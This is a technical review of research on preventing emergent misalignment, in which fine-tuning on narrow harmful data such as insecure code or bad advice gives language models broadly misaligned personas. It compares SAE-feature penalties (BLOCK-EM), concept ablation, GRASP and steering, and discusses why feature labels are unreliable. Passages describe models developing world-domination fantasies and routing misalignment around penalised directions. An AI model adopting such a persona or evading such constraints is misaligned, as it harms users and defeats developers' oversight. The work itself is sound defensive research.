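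Features selected from health advice also worked on finance. This transfer is useful because the selection method compares the original model with a misaligned one, which a developer hoping to prevent misalignment may not have. If features from one domain work in others, the developer has to search only once for each model. The full method also substantially reduced misalignment in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with new features for each.

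A larger set of 42 features, drawn from several comparison models, seemed to do better still, but the paper's figures for it conflict. At λ = 10,000, the reported reduction in misalignment is 97% in one place and 95.1% in another, and the reported rise in task adherence is either 40.37% or 24.65%. Either rise is surprising, because larger sets tended to lower adherence in the finance experiments. The best overall reduction also differs between versions, at up to 95% in the paper's abstract and up to 97% in the conference abstract of *BLOCK-EM*. The result for the original 20 features is safer to rely on.

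### Does it matter which features are penalised?

As a control, Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised 20 randomly chosen features to test whether any penalty would reduce misalignment by interfering with fine-tuning. Misalignment did not fall.

The random-feature control is weaker than it seems. In the open models that Vetter and colleagues studied, only 7 to 27% of SAE features changed their activation at all during fine-tuning. At those rates, a random set of 20 would contain about one to five features that change, and the penalty on the others would be zero whatever the model learned.

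A second control is more informative because it penalized features that do change during harmful fine-tuning. It used the 20 features with the largest changes in activation and skipped both steering stages. Misalignment fell, but much less than with features chosen by the full selection process. This agrees with the finding in GPT-4o and other models that a large change in activation is poor evidence that a feature causes misalignment.

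The direction of the penalty matters as well. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu kept the same 20 features but shuffled their assignment to K⁺ and K⁻, the effect weakened substantially. Penalising only the K⁺ or only the K⁻ features also worked less well than penalising both. This suggests that protective features matter in Llama, as OpenAI found in GPT-4o, and that preventing misalignment involves keeping some features up as well as holding others down.

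The effect comes from several features rather than one. Misalignment declined as Ustaomeroglu and Qu increased the number of penalised features from 1 to 20, with a sharp drop at about 13. Penalising only the three features added between 10 and 13 did little, so the drop depended on penalising enough features together.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu built 15 further sets of 20 to 100 features, using different comparison models and ranking rules, and sets of similar size performed about equally well. Penalising features in the final layer was much less effective than penalising them in layer 20, but the final-layer SAE came from the base version of Llama and may have fitted the chat version less well.

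### Comparison with other defences

Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared BLOCK-EM with four other methods:

- Inoculation prompting adds an explicit request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts, so that the model has less reason to show it unprompted.
- Preventative steering adds an unwanted direction to the activations during training and removes it afterwards. The model then has less to gain by learning to produce that direction itself.
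- KL regularization penalises differences between the next-word probabilities of the fine-tuned and the original model.
- Test-time steering leaves training alone and steers the finished model away from misalignment.

Averaged over the six domains, BLOCK-EM reduced misalignment more than any of the methods it was compared with for the same loss of task adherence. KL regularization tended to lose more task adherence for the same reduction in misalignment, perhaps because it penalizes every change in the model's output, including the intended one.

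For test-time steering, Ustaomeroglu and Qu tried both SAE features and a linear probe, which is a direction fitted to distinguish misaligned activations from aligned ones. They reported only the better of the two and did not say which it was. Reporting both would have compared SAE features with a simpler direction in the same model, on the same prompts. They also did not apply their penalty to a mean-difference direction or a principal component, so BLOCK-EM's advantage could come from the SAE features, from the one-sided penalty, or from intervening during training.

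*Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) tested two related methods in Qwen2.5 models. Inoculation during training on insecure code reduced general misalignment from 4.75% to 0.0%, but the share of the model's code that was insecure also fell, from about 28% to 10%. That weakening of the narrow behaviour would count against inoculation in Ustaomeroglu and Qu's comparison.

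The other method, the reverse of preventative steering, subtracted a persona direction during training. This made misalignment worse in all three training runs, while subtracting random directions of the same size did not. The BLOCK-EM penalty should be less likely to cause such overcompensation, because it stops acting on a feature once the feature returns to its original level.

### Independent evidence

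As of October 2026, no other group is known to have replicated BLOCK-EM. The features have more support than the penalty. Vetter and colleagues, and Arditi and Chen in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, found features that control misalignment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two of the three models that Ustaomeroglu and Qu used.

All the BLOCK-EM runs used low-rank fine-tuning, at rank 16, and the rank can change what a model learns. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code at several ranks. Misalignment was 10.4% at rank 1, 1.3% at rank 64 and 0.3% when they trained all the weights. Low-rank training moved activations towards the persona direction, but full training moved them slightly away from it, so a penalty on rising features would have no effect in full training.

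Full training on bad medical advice, by contrast, made about 22% of answers misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt kept only the largest components of the weight change to find out how much of it this misalignment required. Misalignment returned gradually as they restored more components, so the change was spread over many dimensions. No one has tested whether a penalty on 20 features in one layer could contain it.

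*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) raises a more general criticism, having found that emergent misalignment is sensitive to superficial properties of the training data. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but most of this effect came from a difference in answer length between the good and bad examples. When the lengths matched, the models repeatedly became misaligned and then realigned. A difference in answer length cannot explain the main BLOCK-EM result, because the models with and without the penalty trained on the same answers. It could still change the size of the effect a given dataset produces, so the experiment is worth repeating on data from another source.

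### Misalignment returns with longer training

The results so far come from a single epoch. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued training with the penalty in place, misalignment gradually returned, even at high values of λ. After two epochs at λ = 3,000, about 32% of answers were misaligned. The penalty stayed near zero throughout, so the 20 features were still held down as misalignment returned.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu consider three explanations. The features may have changed their meaning as the model changed, so the penalty no longer restrained the right concepts. The 20 features may have covered only part of what carries misalignment at layer 20, leaving other directions unpenalized. Or the layers after 20 may have learned to produce misalignment from activations that looked normal.

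The SAE still reconstructed the activations well after two epochs, which suggests that the features kept their meaning during fine-tuning. Earlier research also suggests that features usually stay stable when a base model becomes a chat model. But 20 features out of 131,000 could change meaning with little effect on the average reconstruction error, so this explanation is less likely but not ruled out.

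Misalignment still returned when the long training run was repeated with the later layers (21 to 32) frozen, so its return does not depend on changes in those layers.

Activation patching replaces activations in one model with those of another while both process the same text. When the original model's layer-20 activation replaced the misaligned model's at every token the misaligned model generated, misalignment fell to 0%, with no incoherent answers and 2% refusals. The later layers still had their new weights but produced no misalignment from the original model's activations, so the signal for misalignment must already be present by layer 20. The experiment doesn't show which directions carry that signal, because the patch replaced the whole activation.

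Patching only the prompt tokens, one layer at a time, supported the same conclusion. It reduced misalignment more in layers before 20 than in later ones. But some of this difference is expected because an early patch changes the input to every later layer.

The most direct evidence for incomplete coverage came from a second search, in which Ustaomeroglu and Qu used their selection method to compare the original model with the one whose misalignment had returned. They found 20 features at layer 20 that could still steer the model. These features were weaker, with an average combined effect of 14 percentage points on the induction and repair tests, compared with 24 for the original set.

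Penalising 100 features drawn from both searches kept misalignment consistently lower during long training. Larger sets generally suppressed more misalignment whatever their source, so some of the improvement may come from the set's size. Testing 100 features chosen without the second search would show how much came from covering the new route.

### Incomplete coverage and ablation

Misalignment would take time to return if the penalty blocked only some of the directions that cause it. Suppose two directions, a and b, both lead to misaligned answers and both lower the training loss. Each epoch of training moves the activations by 4 along a and by 1 along b, and answers become misaligned once the movements add up to 4. Without a penalty, this happens within the first epoch. If a penalty blocks a, training still moves the activations by 1 per epoch along b, and misalignment appears after four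 epochs. A test after one epoch would find no misalignment, so blocking a would seem to have prevented it.

Projecting out a during fine-tuning would also let training move the model along b. Ablating a at inference happens after training, so the model can't learn to compensate, but whatever it has already learned along b remains. After one ordinary epoch in this example, ablating a would remove 4 units of movement and leave 1. This may be one reason some misalignment survived when Arditi and Chen set ten features to zero.

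A single mean-difference direction can also miss part of the misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt ablated such a direction in a model that they had fully fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers fell from 21.4% to 9.8% when they edited the most effective band of layers, and to 3.1% when they edited all layers, though the answers became somewhat less coherent in the second case. Ablating a direction from a model trained on insecure code did not reduce the misalignment.

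They also compared the persona directions from models trained on code, medical, financial and sports data. Naturally large variations in the activations can make unrelated directions look similar, so they corrected for these first. The code and medical directions had a cosine similarity of 0.27, and the other five pairs had similarities between 0.03 and 0.12. By comparison, directions from repeated training runs on code had similarities of 0.75 to 0.84. The directions for different datasets therefore seem largely separate, with a modest shared part.

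This seems to conflict with BLOCK-EM, where features selected on financial advice also prevented misalignment from vulnerable code. The two studies used different models and data, which may be enough to explain the discrepancy. A set of 20 features can also span up to 20 dimensions, so it could cover several of these separate directions, while a single mean difference would cover only one.

Constraining more dimensions can interfere with learning the narrow task, as it may have done in Nadaf's experiment. In BLOCK-EM's finance experiments, the larger feature sets prevented more misalignment, but the model also tended to give less of the bad financial advice it was being trained to give.

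## Have the three kinds of direction been compared directly?

No known published experiment has ablated mean differences, principal components and SAE features in the same misaligned model. The closest is a study of concept ablation fine-tuning by Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), which used principal components and SAE features. None of the defences that Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared with BLOCK-EM ablated mean differences or principal components. The remaining evidence concerns other behaviours, mainly refusal and general answer quality.

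### Concept ablation fine-tuning

The method needs a misaligned model before it can prevent misalignment in another. It has five steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on the narrow data until it becomes misaligned.
2. Compare its activations with the original model's and extract candidate directions, either principal components or SAE features.
3. Have a person interpret the candidates and choose those that seem to represent the unwanted concept.
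4. Fine-tune the original model on the same data, projecting the chosen directions out of the activations throughout.
5. Switch the projection off and test the model.

According to Drake and Eberstadt, principal components reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct. Nadaf cautions that no single experiment produced the round tenfold figure, and that results within a model differed severalfold between principal components and SAE features. Principal components reportedly did better in both models, but this ranking is unconfirmed because neither Nadaf nor Drake and Eberstadt say which did better.

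Large reductions are also hard to tell apart when there is little misalignment to begin with. Betley and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on insecure code and found that 4.7% of its answers were misaligned. At that rate, 1,000 answers would include about 47 misaligned ones. A tenfold reduction would leave about 5 and a sixfold reduction about 8, a difference that could easily be chance. A threefold reduction would leave about 16, which is probably far enough from 5 to detect with 1,000 answers.

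Adding benign training data may also be an easier way to get the same result. Nadaf reports that Casademunt and colleagues matched the result by adding 100 benign examples, so ablation is mainly useful when a developer can't change the data. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, also got their best overall results from added data. They chose harmless examples that misaligned models predicted much worse than an aligned model did, and mixed these into the harmful training set.

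### Why principal components might win

Even if principal components did reduce misalignment more, they might not isolate it better. Concept ablation fine-tuning applies the same linear projection to principal components and SAE directions. It doesn't use the SAE's encoder, so the study tests SAEs only as a source of directions. Setting the SAE's features to zero could give a different result.

Principal components also have a built-in advantage at removing what fine-tuning changed. The first k components capture the most variance of any k directions in the activation differences they are computed from. A published SAE has to represent all kinds of text, and its features aren't fitted to one pair of models.

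Take the earlier example of two overlapping concepts, with misalignment along w₁ = (1, 0) and bluntness along w₂ = (0.6, 0.8), varying independently and equally. Suppose an SAE has learned w₁ exactly:

| Direction projected out | Total variance removed | Misalignment removed | Bluntness removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First principal component | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| SAE direction w₁ | 68% | 100% | 36% |

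The principal component removes more overall, but the SAE direction removes more of the misalignment and less of the bluntness. If w₂ is instead a second harmful trait, such as contempt for the user, the principal component removes 80% of both traits, while the SAE direction leaves 64% of the second one in place. The misalignment rate might be lower with the principal component, even though only the SAE direction matches a real concept. Emergent misalignment in GPT-4o seems to involve several such traits, so this case is realistic.

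The result also depends on who chooses the directions. Nadaf calls this choice "the method, not an accessory", because ablating the leading components without selecting among them destroyed performance on the intended task. A person can inspect ten principal components closely, but an SAE may have hundreds of candidate features, many with vague or misleading labels. If the SAE features did worse, the cause could be a poor choice among them, a dictionary that lacked the right ones, or too few directions to cover the misalignment, so a different SAE or a different person might reverse the ranking.

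It is also unclear how far the results apply to training data other than insecure code. Drake and Eberstadt argue that removing a persona direction works when the persona is only a shortcut to learning the task, as it may be for insecure code. With openly harmful advice, the persona may be part of what the model must learn. However, their evidence for a harmful effect comes from steering, and projection reduced misalignment even with bad medical advice.

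### Removing what the model already uses

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, object to any method that projects a direction out of the activations during training, because projection removes the model's existing representation of a bad persona along with the link that fine-tuning creates between that persona and the task. They see the link as the problem and think the model may have good uses for the representation. For instance, a model that reviews code for security holes may need to represent what an attacker would do.

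The objection applies to all three kinds of direction, but it is more serious for directions that mix several concepts. Projecting out a direction that is part misalignment and part confident tone takes away the model's existing use of both. If an SAE feature represents only one concept, projecting it out should do less of this damage.

Setting the component to zero during training also creates a mismatch with testing. If the original model's component along a direction is usually −3, fine-tuning with the projection on trains later layers on a component of 0. When the projection is turned off for testing, those layers receive values near −3, which did not occur during fine-tuning. Mean ablation, which would set the component to the original model's average instead, would reduce this mismatch but still remove the variation between prompts.

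Gilligan-Lee and colleagues propose leaving the activations alone and restricting how the weights can change. Their method, GRASP, first fine-tunes the model normally. It then takes the change in each trained weight matrix and finds its top pair of singular vectors, an input pattern v and an output pattern u. These are a counterpart of the first principal component, computed from weights instead of activations. GRASP discards the fine-tuned weights and trains again from the original model, editing the gradient g of each matrix at every step:

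g′ = g − (uᵀ g v) u vᵀ

This blocks changes to how strongly the matrix writes u in response to v. If u and v are both (1, 0) and the gradient is

| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Output 2 | 2 | 4 |

then only the 3 becomes 0. The matrix can still learn to write to output 1 in response to input 2, and whatever connection it already had between input 1 and output 1 stays as it was.

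The method assumes that the strongest change in the weights represents the persona and not the task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that this holds under certain conditions. Ignoring noise that shrinks as the dataset grows, the product |u · u_S| |v · v_S|, which measures how well u and v match the persona's own patterns u_S and v_S, is at least

1 − 2m / (s√r)

Here s is the average strength of the persona's gradient, m is the size of the average task gradient, and r is roughly the number of distinct subtasks in the data. If the task gradient is half as strong as the persona's and there are 25 subtasks, the match is at least 0.8. If the two are equally strong and there are four subtasks, the guaranteed minimum is zero. The persona's gradient is assumed to be much stronger, which is plausible for an aligned model that suddenly sees malicious code but not certain.

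In a 32-billion-parameter coding model trained on insecure code, GRASP removed all measured misalignment and kept 98% of the fine-tuned model's task performance. In a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model trained on bad medical advice, it reduced misalignment about fivefold and preserved task performance. The strongest alternative reduced misalignment as much but ruined task performance. These results suggest that removing less can work better, at least when the removal is restricted to the right part of the weights.

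Nadaf's results from a 14-billion-parameter model are less encouraging. Blocking the persona subspace in the weight updates had no effect there, perhaps because Nadaf took the subspace from activations. Nadaf also subtracted the persona component from the weight changes of an already misaligned model, but that component was only 0.3% of the total. A constraint on directions taken from the weight changes, which is closer to GRASP, lowered misaligned answers only from 22.6% to 20.9%. It also weakened the model's ability to portray a capable bad character on request.

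Some evidence also suggests that projection harms ordinary learning less than Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fear. Nadaf fine-tuned a model on benign data with the persona subspace projected out, and it learned the task completely. But the task score came from the same alignment judge as the misalignment results, so other kinds of damage could have gone undetected.

### Adding the direction during training

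Persona vectors, developed by Chen and colleagues (2025), are mean differences. To find an "evil" vector e, the researchers have a model answer questions under an evil and a helpful system prompt, keep the questions where both prompts had the intended effect, and subtract the average activations under the helpful prompt from those under the evil one. Preventative steering, one of the defences in the BLOCK-EM comparison, adds a multiple of e to the activations during fine-tuning instead of projecting e out. The model can therefore still use differences between prompts along e while it learns, which projection would remove.

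Kaczér and colleagues compared preventative steering, using a persona vector computed as a mean difference, with KL regularization, inoculation prompting, a penalty on all changes in activations, and added training data. Steering was very effective at preventing emergent misalignment in ordinary fine-tuning, and answers stayed coherent. But it made the model worse at learning the narrow harmful behaviour, and in reinforcement learning it could stop the model from learning at all. The comparison included no SAE features or principal components, so it doesn't show whether a mean difference works better than either.

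Chen and colleagues also tried penalising changes along a trait's direction. According to Nadaf, the penalty failed because the model learned to represent the trait along other directions. This resembles the return of misalignment under BLOCK-EM and suggests that replacing SAE features with a mean difference would not solve the problem of incomplete coverage.

### Refusal in six models

For refusal, there is a direct comparison of mean differences and principal components. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SKIN-DEEP*, ablated several kinds of direction in six chat models and measured how often each model still refused 100 harmful requests. The mean difference came from harmful and harmless prompts. They also tested a contrastive principal component, which looks for variance that alignment training added. It is the unit vector v that maximises

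vᵀ (Σ_chat − α Σ_base) v

where Σ_chat and Σ_base are the covariance matrices of the chat model's and the base model's activations on the same prompts. With α = 100, as in this study, a direction with variance 5 in the chat model and 4 in the base model scores 5 − 400 = −395. One with variance 1 in the chat model and 0.005 in the base model scores 0.5. The method therefore strongly favours directions that the base model hardly uses.

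Asterisks mark falls large enough that the 95% interval lies entirely below the interval for the unedited model:

| Model | No ablation | First principal component | Contrastive component | Mean difference | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 2%* | 17% | 14% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86% | 84% | 86% | 68%* | 86% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 31% | 8%* | 9%* | 13%* | 28% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 22% | 17% | 11% | 6%* | 21% |
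| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 4% | 0% | 5% | 2% | 5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 96% | 93% | 96% | 92% | 96% |

The best direction depends on the model, so an experiment on one model could support either method. The mean difference clearly reduced refusal in three models and the first principal component in two, but they had similar effects only in Mistral 7B v0.2. In Llama, the principal component removed most refusals while the mean difference had no effect. In Qwen, the mean difference worked better.

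Ablation can also strengthen the behaviour it is meant to remove. Ablating Llama's fourth principal component raised refusal from 14% to 32%. In emergent misalignment, Li and colleagues found that ablating the insecure-code direction made a medical model more misaligned.

The comparison has several weaknesses. Three of the models refused less than a quarter of the harmful requests even without ablation, so ablation had little refusal to remove. Lee and colleagues edited only one layer, chosen because it separated harmful from harmless prompts most clearly, but that may not be the layer where refusal is easiest to prevent. Later layers may also have restored the missing component. Soligo and colleagues removed less misalignment when they ablated a direction in one layer than when they ablated it in all layers.

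The study's most useful lesson for emergent misalignment is that methods need to be tested on several models before they are ranked. Its rankings may not hold for misalignment, because a refusal direction can be computed from the prompt alone, while misalignment directions usually come from whole answers. The study also did not test SAE features.

### Fixed and changing sets of SAE features

*DSPA* (Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) compares SAE features with a simpler direction for making a model's answers more like those that people prefer, rather than for ablating emergent misalignment. The simpler direction came from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Of the two SAE methods, one edited the same features for every prompt, while the other, DSPA, chose features according to the prompt.

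DSPA first records which features of the prompt tend to go with which differences between good and bad answers. For a new prompt, it uses these associations to choose features to suppress. At each token it finds the largest feature value M, then lowers each chosen feature that is active:

zⱼ′ = max(zⱼ − αM, 0)

If M is 10 and α is 0.4, a chosen feature with a value of 6 falls to 2, one with a value of 3 falls to 0, and inactive ones stay at 0. Only the resulting change is added to the activation. This is a partial version of setting a feature to zero, so, unlike projection, it uses the encoder.

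GPT-4o graded the answers on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions scored out of 10:

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 3.91 | 4.39 |
| Simpler direction | 4.32 | 4.36 |
| Fixed SAE features | 3.49 | 4.33 |
| Prompt-dependent SAE features (DSPA) | 4.39 | 5.02 |

In both models, the fixed SAE features did worse than the simpler direction and worse than DSPA. In Qwen3-8B, DSPA also beat the simpler direction, 4.86 to 4.48. The choice of features seems to matter at least as much as the use of an SAE. Wedgwood and colleagues cite Arad and colleagues (2025) for the related point that steering works when the chosen features influence the model's output, and that how often a feature is active is not a sufficient guide. The searches for misalignment features in GPT-4o and in open models led to the same conclusion.

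However, on AlpacaEval, another test of open-ended answers, DSPA scored 20.00 in Gemma 2 9B, better than the simpler direction (18.88) but worse than no intervention (21.12). Language models graded both tests and may favour certain styles.

Choosing features for each prompt may help less with emergent misalignment. Wedgwood and colleagues found that most features behind preferences concerned an answer's style and organisation, and what makes a good answer varies with the question. But a misaligned persona seems to affect many unrelated questions in much the same way, so a fixed set of features might be enough. BLOCK-EM supports this to some extent, since one set of 20 features worked across six training domains.

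### Misleading cues in training data

*Steering Fine Tuning with Targeted Concept Ablation*, a workshop paper, tested SAE features on a problem closer to emergent misalignment. More than one rule gave the right answers on the training data, and the researchers ablated features during fine-tuning so that the model would learn the intended rule. One task contained a misleading association with gender. In the other, the model was supposed to answer some multiple-choice questions and ignore others. Ablating the chosen features led the model to learn the intended rule in 13 of 17 cases, significantly more often than ablating random features.

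This is good evidence that removing a concept during training can change which rule a model learns, and one explanation for emergent misalignment is that the model learns one rule when it could have learned another. But a harmful persona is harder to name than gender or the subject of a question, and harder to separate from the task, which is giving harmful advice. The random control also doesn't show whether a mean difference between examples with and without the misleading cue would have worked as well.

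## Can feature labels be trusted, and what does feature splitting do to an ablation?

Researchers who ablate SAE features usually choose them by their labels, short descriptions such as "sarcastic advice". A label gives a fair idea of which text activates a feature, but it is weak evidence of what removing the feature will do. An SAE can also split one concept across many features, so that removing the one with the best label leaves most of the concept in place. A second training run on the same data may split the concept differently.

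### How a feature gets its label

The oldest method of labeling a feature is to run the SAE over a large collection of text and read the few passages that activate the feature most strongly. These passages can be unrepresentative, because a feature that responds most strongly to cruel insults might also respond weakly to any blunt remark.

Another method is to find the tokens that the feature promotes. The unembedding matrix W converts the residual stream after the last layer into one score per token in the vocabulary. Multiplying W by the feature's decoder direction d gives each token a score, and the highest-scoring tokens are the ones that d would make more likely if it reached the output unchanged. A feature in a middle layer passes through many more layers before the output, so its real effect may be quite different.

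Large dictionaries need automated feature descriptions. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the typical procedure. A language model reads documents from across a feature's range of activation and writes a description of 10 to 20 tokens. To check the description, a model given no other information about the feature predicts which tokens of a new text activate it. When searching for misalignment features, Vetter and colleagues took descriptions from Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues SAE features, and had GPT-5-mini write any that were missing.

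### How accurate are the labels?

The check can fail for rare features. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that fires on two unrelated subjects, Socrates and Los Angeles, which together account for about one token in 10,000. A random sample of 1,000 tokens has a 90% chance of containing neither. A description that mentions only Socrates would then look perfect, because it would correctly predict that the feature is inactive on every token. A misaligned persona is probably also rare in ordinary text, so a useful check must deliberately include passages that activate the feature.

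Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, did include them. One language model wrote a one-sentence description of each feature, and another used it to judge up to 50 excerpts that activated the feature and 50 that didn't. The score is the chance that the judge rates a random activating excerpt above a random inactive one, so guessing gives 0.5. In a harder version, the inactive excerpts activated a different feature with a similar direction. These are the scores when Qwen2.5-32B wrote the descriptions and Mistral Small 24B judged them:

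| Model | Random features | Random features, harder test | 100 most important features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.76 |

In three of these models, the descriptions were nearly worthless for the most important features, meaning those whose removal raises the model's loss most. The choice of labeller also matters, since GPT-2's figure rose from 0.47 to 0.67 when the two language models swapped roles.

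The harder test is more relevant to ablation. A description of a sarcasm feature might easily distinguish sarcasm from cooking recipes but not from malice or dark humour. Scores of 0.67 or 0.68 suggest that labels identify the general area of meaning better than the exact feature.

One can also reverse the check by writing new text that fits the label and seeing whether the feature activates. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two cases where Neuronpedia's labels failed this test. A feature labelled "web development instructions" responded to the programming language Dart, but not to text about web development. Another had a label about third-person singular verbs but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. *SAEExplainer* presents a rival labelling method, and its examples show the kind of error but not how common it is. A label can pass one test and fail the other, so it is worth running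 both, as *SAGE* (2025) does when it measures predictive and generative accuracy.

### Why an accurate label may not predict a feature's effect

Researchers can know exactly what text activates a feature without knowing how later layers use it. A feature might detect sarcasm in a user's message without making the model's own answer sarcastic. Conversely, the provocative feature in GPT-4o activates on ordinary political argument, but steering with it makes the model produce incendiary text.

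When Vetter and colleagues compared features chosen by label with random features, they found that labels help, but four out of five of the features chosen by label still caused no misalignment. For an ablation, a label is therefore best treated as a reason to test a feature.

Ablating a feature may have little effect even if the feature steers the model strongly, because feature splitting may have spread the same concept across several features.

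### Feature splitting

Feature splitting happens when a concept that has one feature in a small SAE has two or more in a larger one. A single feature for mathematics may become separate features for algebra and geometry. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) credits Bricken and colleagues (2023) with first describing feature splitting.

Chanin and colleagues studied splitting on a task with known answers, identifying the first letter of a word. They trained classifiers limited to k SAE features and measured their F1 score, which combines precision (the share of positive answers that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases found). If adding one more feature raised F1 by more than 0.03, they counted that feature as part of a split. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, the letter L had two features, one for lowercase and one for uppercase. Splitting was more common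 in sparser SAEs.

This kind of split need not cause much trouble, because both L features are easy to recognise and a researcher can remove both. Misalignment is harder to handle because nobody has a list of its parts, so a researcher can't tell whether they have found every feature to remove.

### Feature absorption

In feature absorption, a general feature fails to fire in some cases it should cover, because a more specific feature represents the general concept there instead. This happens when concepts form a hierarchy, which Chanin and colleagues define as a parent concept that is present whenever its child is. For instance, "starts with S" is a parent of the word "short".

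Sparsity training encourages absorption. Suppose the parent and child have directions p and c at right angles, each with strength 1. The SAE can represent them with two active features, one for each, whose values add up to 2, or with a single feature along (p + c)/√2, whose value is √2 ≈ 1.41. Both reconstructions are equally good, but the single feature has a 29% lower sparsity penalty.

To test this explanation, Chanin and colleagues generated data from four concepts with directions at right angles in 50 dimensions. The first concept was present 25% of the time and each of the others 5%. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When the second concept could occur only alongside the first, the first feature stopped firing whenever the second concept was present, and the second feature's decoder direction became a combination of both concepts' directions.

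The same thing happens in real models. In Gemma-2-2B, one feature detects words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it does not fire on "short". A feature for the word "short" fires instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction found by a supervised classifier, about a fifth of the main feature's similarity. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes about as much of the letter information. Removing this feature damaged the model's ability to spell "short" far more than removing any other feature did. When Chanin and colleagues first projected the classifier's direction out of the feature, removing what was left no longer had a significant effect.

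They also measured how often absorption happens. They took the words that the classifier identified correctly but on which none of the main features for that letter fired. For each word, they looked for one other feature that clearly did the most to support the correct spelling, and counted the word as absorbed if that feature's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the classifier's. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the classifier got right. This is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out cases where several features together take over the main feature's role or where the main feature still fires weakly.

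Every SAE they tested showed some absorption, and wider and sparser ones showed more. The dictionary that Wang and colleagues searched in GPT-4o is much wider than any of these, so absorption may be worse there, though no known study has measured it. No SAE feature matched the classifier's accuracy. A direction computed from labelled examples may therefore cover a concept more completely than a single SAE feature.

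For misalignment, the parent concept might be a malicious persona and the child malicious medical advice. Setting the parent feature to zero would leave the medical answers unchanged, because the feature isn't active there. Projection is less vulnerable to this problem. In the synthetic data, the parent feature's decoder direction still matched the parent concept perfectly, so projecting it out would remove that concept even where the feature was inactive.

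### One misalignment concept in eight features

Suppose a dictionary divides misalignment among eight features, one each for medicine, law, finance and five other fields, and each fires on an eighth of the misaligned answers. If 40% of the model's answers are misaligned, and setting the medical feature to zero corrects every answer on which it fires, the rate falls only to 35%, because the other seven eighths of the misaligned answers remain misaligned.

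Removing all eight features deals with every case but takes more away. Let the direction of feature j be

dⱼ = 0.6 m + 0.48 t + 0.64 sⱼ

where m is misalignment, t is a confident tone that all eight features share, and sⱼ is the subject of field j. All of these are unit vectors at right angles to each other. A misaligned answer activates its feature with a value of 10. The table gives each activation's components for misalignment, tone and the answer's own subject:

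| Edit | Misaligned medical answer | Misaligned legal answer | Harmless medical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (6, 4.8, 6.4) | (6, 4.8, 6.4) | (0, 0, 5) |
| Set the medical feature to zero | (0, 0, 0) | (6, 4.8, 6.4) | (0, 0, 5) |
| Set all eight features to zero | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 5) |
| Project out all eight directions | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (−0.4, −0.3, 0.6) |
| Project out the average direction | (0, 0, 5.6) | (0, 0, 5.6) | (−0.4, −0.3, 5.0) |

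Every edit that removes all of the misalignment also removes the shared tone. Setting all eight features to zero also removes the subject from the misaligned answers, but it leaves the harmless answer unchanged as long as no feature fires on it. Projecting out all eight directions reduces the harmless answer's medical component from 5 to 0.6 and adds 0.6 of each of the other seven subjects, so later layers can no longer use these components to identify the answer's subject.

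The average direction removes misalignment in all eight fields and preserves most of the subject. A mean difference over all eight fields would give this direction if the aligned answers activated none of the features. Feature splitting can therefore favour a mean difference over the SAE features.

However, the average works only because the eight directions overlap heavily, with a cosine of 0.59 between each pair. If the cosine between pairs is c, projecting out the average removes (1 + 7c)/8 of each feature's squared length, which is 64% at c = 0.59 but only 21% at c = 0.1. In the 0.59 case, what remains contains no misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt's corrected cosines between misalignment directions from different training data were mostly in the lower range, near 0.1, which suggests a single average could miss much of the effect.

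Misalignment does seem to be spread across several features in real dictionaries. Vetter and colleagues found three features in Gemma 2 9B that could each raise misalignment above 30%, and the kind of misalignment differed between them. On the same prompt, steering with one led to fantasies of world domination, another to strict moral rules about gender, and the third to calls for collective action.

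Steering away from the world-domination feature brought misalignment close to 1% in all three fine-tuned versions of Gemma 2, whereas removing one feature barely helps in the eight-feature example. The results can differ because steering subtracts the feature's direction at every token, whether or not the feature is active, so it can also reduce misalignment that the SAE assigns to other features. Setting the same feature to zero might have reduced misalignment much less.

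### Different seeds, different features

The random seed that sets an SAE's initial weights affects which features it learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 features on activations from one of Llama 3 8B's feedforward networks. When they changed only the seed, just 30% of the features recurred. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty, even at the same level of sparsity. They conclude that the features an SAE learns are a useful way to divide up activations, not a complete list of the features the model really uses.

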